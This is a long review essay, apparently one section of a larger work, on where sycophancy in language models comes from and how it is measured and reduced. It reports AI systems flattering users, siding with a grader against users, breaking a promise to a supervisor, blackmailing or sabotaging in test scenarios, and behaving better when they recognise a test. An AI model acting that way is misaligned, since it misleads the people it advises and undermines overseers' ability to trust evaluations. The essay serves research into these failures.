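Human reluctance to disagree could influence a model through pretraining or fine-tuning, and raters' liking for agreement could influence it through preference training. The stage at which sycophancy appears is therefore a clue to its source, but an imperfect one, because many of the example answers now used in fine-tuning come from other AI models that had already been through preference training.

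### How a reward can increase agreement

Much of the later debate starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then analysed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's training data. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions tested. When the correction came with an explanation, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. But optimising answers with that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and the assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The people who judged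 answers about misconceptions were also not the users who held them, so their errors show that a false answer can fool an outsider, but not that users like agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before this training. In the idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(β × its reward), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. The new probability of agreeing is

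p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

As an invented example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β is 1 and 65% if β is 2. This kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so it would change nothing if the model never agreed to begin with, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero.

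When β is small, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. When β is large, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 4. Agreeing answers then score half a point less on average. With β at 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With β at 1, it rises from 20% to 59%, because the model has learned to give the charming answer.

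Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can affect which group scores higher. Each such pair has a log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the standard model of choices fits the raters, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is above zero. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, they might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They would then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative.

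Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers rose, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, so a reward model's overall effect on sycophancy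 depends on the mix of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the first example, with β at 1, the penalty is one point, which cancels the advantage and returns agreement to 20%. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. Developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the user's claims were false. The penalty would also not reduce agreement below the original 20%.

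### What raters prefer

If the user is right, a preference for answers that agree with them isn't a preference for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader on three sets of human comparisons to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. In a check on 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

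The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

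HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Raters had only a weak overall preference for agreement, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models. Its users clearly preferred answers that went along with invalid moral claims, such as a mistaken belief that they had treated someone fairly.

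The datasets differ in the rater's role, which is another example of hidden context. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, HH-RLHF's raters were paid to choose as if they had made the requests themselves, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena's high figure fits the conjecture that the people who made the requests are the most biased raters, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

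Even when agreement is appropriate, a reward model may learn to score agreement instead of correctness, because if users are usually right, answers that agree with them will usually be correct. A program watching the cook whose colleagues asked for help only when they needed it had the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk, but they didn't train a model on the comparisons to test for it.

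The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge's instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony in one version, and its opposite in the other. For social harmony, the judge was told to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the versions that emphasised the value and 36.9% in those that suppressed it. It was higher with emphasis for all 20 values tested. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

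Some sycophancy depends on what the assistant knows about the user when it answers. In 14 finished models, putting a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the judges' instructions.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three small open models whose developers had released a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage. They used three tests:

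- The factual test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objected.
- The opinion test measured how often it took the user's side on politics, philosophy or AI research, so a score of 50% is neutral.
- The social test measured how often it validated users, avoided giving them direct guidance or accepted their framing of a problem.

The scores in the table are percentages. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the last column shows scores after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

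| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
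| Social: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Every model's score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

The 92% understates preference training's role in some cases, because the base models' scores were already high. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 12.7 points in fine-tuning and another 7.2 in preference training, which is over a third of the total rise. Still, the social scores rose by 27 to 35 points before preference training began, which is strong evidence for Yang and colleagues' view.

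Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning and preference data evoked it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly were all fine-tuning datasets, and datasets about invented personas also tended to evoke it strongly.

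This is weaker evidence than the test scores. Preference training works on the difference between winning and losing answers, so the average level in the data may matter little. In all three models' preference data, the winning answers evoked the pattern more than the losing ones.

### Preference training without human raters

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, but found a large effect of preference training. They had the user object to the model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

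OLMo 3's developers chose the winning answers without human raters. For about half of the pairs, they treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. For nearly all the others, GPT-4.1 picked the winner. The answers looked harmless. In the whole dataset, Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples of a user correcting a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly backed down.

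The sycophancy came from the difference between the two Qwen models. The larger one was 22.5 times as likely to back down when tested, and training OLMo 3 to prefer its answers over the smaller model's made OLMo 3 back down 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the preference, the rate fell to 0.6%. In 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the gap in sycophancy between the two models predicted much of the variation in the result (R² = 0.76). Training only to copy the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase.

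A preference stage can therefore make an assistant sycophantic even if nobody involved likes agreement. The assistant has learned from another AI model, which could itself have become sycophantic from human raters, human text or yet another model.

These results also limit what we can learn about people from *Don't Blame The Preferences*. According to Blank and colleagues, the official preference data for Tülu 3 came entirely from AI judgements, so the preference stage used few or no human choices in at least two of Yang and colleagues' three models. The small effect of that stage in those models is weak evidence of what happens when human raters like agreement.

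Yang and colleagues' factual test showed a rise of only 3.3 points for OLMo 3, whereas Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, some citing supposed sources. The model was already abandoning 60% of its correct answers after fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase. The two studies also used different questions.

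### Claims in the question and objections afterwards

The word "sycophancy" may also cover behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared two of them in 13 checkpoints from five model families, one when the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question and the other when the user objected to the model's answer.

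They measured how strongly a model favoured its answer as well as whether it changed that answer. The model's "lead" is the log-odds of its own answer against the one the user suggests, and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a model favours C over B by 20 to 1, a lead of 3.0. If "I think the answer is B" has a push of 2, the model still favours C, by 2.7 to 1. A model that favoured C by only 3 to 1 would switch to B under the same push.

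Post-training (all training after pretraining) made the lead 2 to 20 times larger. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often than the base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion pushed them no less. A low rate of changed answers can mean that a model resists changing any answer, including a wrong one.

Every base model already deferred to suggestions in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In ten such comparisons across four datasets, the difference went in the same direction for the base models and their finished versions in 196 of 200 cases. This deference need not reflect a tendency to please, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. A model may also have learned from its training text that what professors say tends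 to be true.

Objections after the answer had a different effect. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but the finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Yao and colleagues could test only three base models this way, because a fourth stopped giving usable answers. Base models aren't built for conversation, so some of them may have kept their answers because they didn't treat the objection as something to respond to.

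Models already backed down in conversation after fine-tuning. Tülu 3 did so most often at that stage and less often after preference training, whereas OLMo 2 did so more often after every stage. The other two studies found the same difference between the families. Preference training made Tülu 3 back down less often and OLMo 3 more often. The studies therefore mostly agree about individual models, even though they seem to disagree about preference training. The training recipe varies between models, including which models or judges supplied the comparisons.

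Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested five model families with misleading cues such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer. In four families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as many times as the finished model. For Llama 3.1, the base model switched 11 times and the finished model about 5,950 times. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models switch more often than finished models when the suggestion comes with the question. Gupta and colleagues' totals depend partly on how many questions each model got right without the cue, because only a change from a right answer counted as a switch. The two studies also used different prompts, and neither shows which difference explains the conflict.

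Shapira and colleagues' theory is compatible with all of these results. It predicts how a given reward will affect a given model, but it doesn't predict that preference training will raise the average score in every model. In their own data, the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

### Siding with the grader

When a user rates answers to her own questions, we can't tell whether the assistant has learned to please her or to please whoever does the rating. To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) contrasts what the grader rewards with what everyone else wants. It studies four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. An automated program graded the model's work.

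Højmark and colleagues used a method that would be impossible with human subjects. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. A model that serves users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases. The researchers also tested cases where the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law.

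On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earliest one did, whichever party was on the other side. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the side the models favoured changed much less. The models had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

Højmark and colleagues then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When a late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it had learned the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader affected behaviour much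 more at the late checkpoint.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a simpler case from a late checkpoint. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The results come from one training run and mostly concern code. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the invented documents better, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other explanations they checked accounted for the increase. They also trained other models to please a particular party, and the method usually identified that party correctly. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests.

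The model ignored what users wanted, so this behaviour isn't sycophancy towards them. But it suggests how sycophancy could develop if the user were the grader. A model that had learned to look for whatever its grader rewards might flatter or correct each user, depending on which that user rewards. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on a model trained mainly on users' ratings.

### Unhelpful requests and reluctant helpers

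Apart from Højmark and colleagues' experiments, these studies mostly measure whether a model agrees with what the user says, not whether it carries out a request that won't help the user. None of the tests would detect an assistant that firmly corrected the shopkeeper's arithmetic but still adjusted her sales forecast until the shop appeared to break even.

The two problems may not begin at the same stage of training, since even deferring to a suggestion and backing down after an objection seem to have different origins. Fine-tuning is an obvious possible cause of unhelpful compliance, because it is meant to teach models to do what people ask. Researchers could test this by giving each checkpoint requests that, like the shopkeeper's, conflict with the user's own interests.

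None of these studies traces the imitation route directly either. Sycophancy that appears before preference training could come from copying reluctant helpers, from text in which the person making a claim is usually right, or from example answers written by other models. Qwen 2.5 was the exception among Gupta and colleagues' five model families, in that its base model followed misleading cues more often than its finished model. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter and write some of the pretraining text, which may be the reason.

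Yang and colleagues made a start by scoring the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit users' answers to questions. The dataset evoked the sycophancy pattern less than the models' fine-tuning or preference data did. But Reddit users can ignore any question they don't want to answer, so few of those who answered were likely giving in to pressure.

A direct test would need examples of help from people who were asked in person, along with their private reports of whether they would rather have refused. Researchers could then train one copy of a base model on the willing helpers' replies and another on the reluctant helpers' replies to the same requests. If the second copy complied more often with requests that did not benefit the asker, it would have learned to give in from the reluctant helpers.

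## Tests of assistants in use, and attempts to change them

Researchers can check who is right when a user disputes a fact, but not when she asks whether she was unfair to her sister. People now often ask chatbots personal questions like this. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call an assistant socially sycophantic if it protects the user's self-image too much. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect face with praise, or by avoiding anything the user might not want to hear.

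### Flattery in personal advice

ELEPHANT is a set of tests for four kinds of social sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also measured three of them: validating users, avoiding clear guidance and accepting users' framing of a problem. The fourth, moral sycophancy, means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between March and September 2025. All 11 are more than a year older than today's best models. The tests used 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o classified the models' answers and agreed with human judges at least 83% of the time.

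| | People, general advice | Models, general advice | Models compared with people, posters at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 22% | 72% | +50 points |
| Avoids clear guidance | 21% | 84% | +57 points |
| Accepts the framing | 60% | 88% | +34 points |

Some of this gap may arise because the Reddit answers were popular comments by strangers. A friend or counsellor would probably have offered more comfort. Chatbots also tend to write longer answers, which leaves more room for a sympathetic sentence.

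The moral test, which doesn't need a human baseline, uses 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the person who posted. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and the models then judged each version separately. On average, they cleared both people in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for the worst model, Llama 3 8B.

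Although the test changes only who is asking about the conflict, a model could clear both people because it rarely blames anyone, not because it favours the user. One of the team's experiments suggests that this explains much of the result. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user seemed to be asking about somebody else, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate went from 67% to 68%. The models may have guessed that the user was the person in the story, and each version still gave one side's account. Even so, we would expect a larger drop if the models were mainly flattering the user.

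The scores also depend on the type of model and how people access it. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. ELEPHANT's researchers mostly used developer interfaces, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same model can behave differently in the chat window ordinary users see.

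### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such advice affects the people who receive it. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Their headline figure, that models did so 49% more often than people, seems to be a difference in percentage points averaged over three sets of prompts. On general advice, people endorsed 39% of actions and the models averaged about 48 points more. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the range as 38 to 55 points. The models endorsed 51% of the actions that Reddit users had condemned, and 47% of harmful or dishonest ones, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work.

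These percentages leave out answers that took no side. On the general questions, a typical model took a side about 885 times out of 3,027.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed the person in their position, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after endorsement than after criticism, on a scale from 1 to 7.

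| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a clear difference to these effects, although participants trusted an answer less if they thought an AI had written it. Flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

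The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Right after the advice, the researchers measured what people intended to do, but they didn't check whether people later made up. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right to stand their ground.

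Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher. An exit option would not expose this problem as it does with charity collectors, because people who receive flattering advice want more of it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

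The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

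This fits the experiments, in which people gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of user ratings on the model can't be isolated. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause. A hacker who claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions compared them before and after the withdrawal, and found changes that could have encouraged flattery.

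The April update showed how far a model can depart from its developer's stated aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune that the company's Model Spec "has an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". In its equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to consider users' long-term interests as well as their immediate wishes, and not to flatter them. Anthropic also hopes that Claude's help will come from something more like generosity than servility, which is close to the distinction between altruism and compliance.

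OpenAI said it had tried to minimise sycophancy in GPT-5. In ELEPHANT's general advice test, GPT-5 avoided clear guidance 32 points more often than people did, compared with 78 points for GPT-4o. But it validated users almost as much as GPT-4o did (44 points above people, compared with 56), and was the model least likely to challenge a doubtful assumption.

### Requests that make no sense

An assistant can also please people by doing something pointless that they asked for. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, a request might ask for a note telling patients to switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen, which is Tylenol's active ingredient. The models had enough information to spot the mistake, but some complied with every request.

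The published version, *When helpfulness backfires*, blames an excessive emphasis on helpfulness, which it defines as fulfilling a query efficiently and in a seemingly useful way. By that definition, a pointless note can count as helpful. Compliance fell sharply when the prompt allowed the model to refuse and reminded it to recall the relevant facts first. Permission to refuse works a little like the opt-out box on the charity leaflet, though it needn't relieve any discomfort and may only change what the model treats as the task.

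Of the four combinations of asked and useful, these requests fall under asked but useless. Like the cook who agreed to most useless requests, the models may be responding mainly to being asked, but the size of this effect is unknown without a comparison in which nobody asks.

Ordinary benchmarks cover help that is both requested and useful, since they set a task and mark the result. Tests of useful help that nobody requested are much harder to find. The closest is ELEPHANT's set of 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The user hasn't asked anyone to question the assumption, but doing so might help her. The models left it unchallenged in 86% of cases. These statements have no human baseline, so we don't know how often a considerate person would have questioned the assumption. Neither study measures how often assistants add help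 that is neither requested nor useful.

One experiment could cover all four cases. The shopkeeper would upload a sales forecast whose loan formula is either right or wrong, and ask the assistant either to fix the formula or just to tidy the layout. An assistant that serves her interests should point out a wrong formula even if she only asked about the layout, and should leave a correct one alone even if she asked for a fix. Comparing how often the assistant flags or changes the formula in each case would show separately how much her need and her request affect what it does.

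This would still leave out requests that make sense but work against the person making them. An assistant can refuse the drug requests for accuracy alone, because they contain a factual contradiction. The shopkeeper's break-even forecast has none, so the assistant would have to consider what she will do with it.

### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

The easiest remedy is to tell an assistant to flatter less, but this can overcorrect. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues found that models with such instructions stopped comforting people even when comfort was appropriate. With the words "when it is appropriate to do so" added, GPT-4o accepted only about 2% of users' framings on general advice, compared with 60% for people, so it must often have disputed sound ones. Yet it validated about 93% of users, more than it had without any instruction.

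Training gave better results on some measures. The team made pairs of answers to the same prompt and trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the validating answer where people had validated the user, and the other answer where they hadn't. On posts where the poster was at fault, the model's validation rate fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 points below. On general advice, it fell from 59 points above to 12 below, so some users would now get less validation than strangers had offered.

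The same method failed on framing, where the score on general advice was 30 points above people's before training and 32 points above it after. This may be because a single message doesn't show whether the user's description is accurate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask. If someone says "I really think I can do this job", it could ask about her qualifications. But an assistant that asked for evidence every time would be tiresome.

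Chen and colleagues report that models trained on illogical drug requests rejected nearly all such requests, including kinds they had not seen in training, and kept their general abilities. A model could reach the same rejection rate by rejecting drug requests in general, so the rate means little unless the model still carries out similar requests that make sense.

Another approach is to collect the rating later. The shopkeeper might give the optimistic forecast a thumbs-up in January and regret it in June, when she can't pay the rent. Cheng and colleagues point to work by Liang and others in 2025 on training models with feedback about such consequences, which addresses the weakness OpenAI admitted in its use of short-term feedback. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and simulated ones may be inaccurate. The delay also wouldn't always help, because someone who never apologised to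 her sister may still feel, a year later, that the chatbot was right.

AI agents can now devise training methods that reduce alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one kind of failure at a time, from a list of ten. The paper gives sycophancy and deception as examples of failures that public benchmarks can measure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and then worked to improve its scores. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

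Success of this kind depends on a benchmark that measures the right thing, which is difficult with sycophancy because a model can show little of one form and much of another. GPT-4o did badly and Gemini did best in ELEPHANT, the reverse of their ranking in an earlier study based on factual questions. An agent that improved a model's score on factual questions could leave its advice about quarrels as flattering as before.

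### Teaching reasons instead of answers

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries over to situations unlike those used in training. They tested models in fictional scenarios where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time.

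The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The rate fell to about 1%, although the assistant in these examples never faced a dilemma of its own. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each example answer to fit the constitution more closely, since the rate was 19% without that step.

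In other experiments, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on scenarios like the test lowered the test score but didn't improve behaviour in separate audits. A low sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence if the developer trained on similar questions. These experiments didn't measure sycophancy. Teaching reasons might reduce it too, since an assistant that has learned why honest advice matters might give it in cases its training never covered. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward, and a reward for users' approval could undo some of the improvement.

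Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how far training carries over. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training transferred badly. They succeeded with methods chosen after many attempts, and mostly on older and smaller models.

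### Whether an assistant cares

An assistant that passes all of these tests may have been trained to respond to users' interests, or it may have learned what testers look for. Its answers could be identical in both cases, like the $10 gifts from a willing donor and a reluctant one. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change something that doesn't affect anyone's welfare and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes.

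In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, an AI had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the research was worth just as much to patients. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on being in the role of Claude.

Assistants can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Suppressing the pattern could have disturbed the model in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the model would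 behave as well when it doesn't recognise a test.

People's kindness also varies with things that shouldn't matter. Batson's participants were more willing to help Elaine when she seemed to share their values, but few people would conclude that the participants didn't care about her at all. Inconsistency in an assistant means that its good behaviour in one setting is poor evidence of how it will behave in another, but it likewise doesn't prove that nothing in the assistant responds to the user's interests.

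Reading a model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to asking helpers about their motives, and it has some of the same problems. The reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to examine models' internal activity directly.

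One of ELEPHANT's experiments hints at what such work might find. Cheng and colleagues tested publicly available versions of two Llama models adjusted with inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with truthful answers. In the 70B model, validation on general advice fell from 56 points above people to 18, but framing hardly changed (30 points before, 28 after), and the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides fell only from 67% to 62%. In the 8B model, validation barely fell. The method apparently doesn't strengthen whatever makes a model question a user's account, so a more truthful model could still be sycophantic.

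The experiment didn't test whether pleasing users and helping them depend on different internal patterns. Testing this would require cases where the two conflict, like the shopkeeper's forecast. Researchers could look for separate patterns that track whether an answer will please the shopkeeper and whether it will serve her interests, then suppress the one that tracks pleasing her. If the assistant still did useful work for her and started to warn her about the lease, its help would not have depended on her approval. This would be better evidence of concern for her interests than any number of good answers, though it wouldn't show that the assistant feels anything for her.
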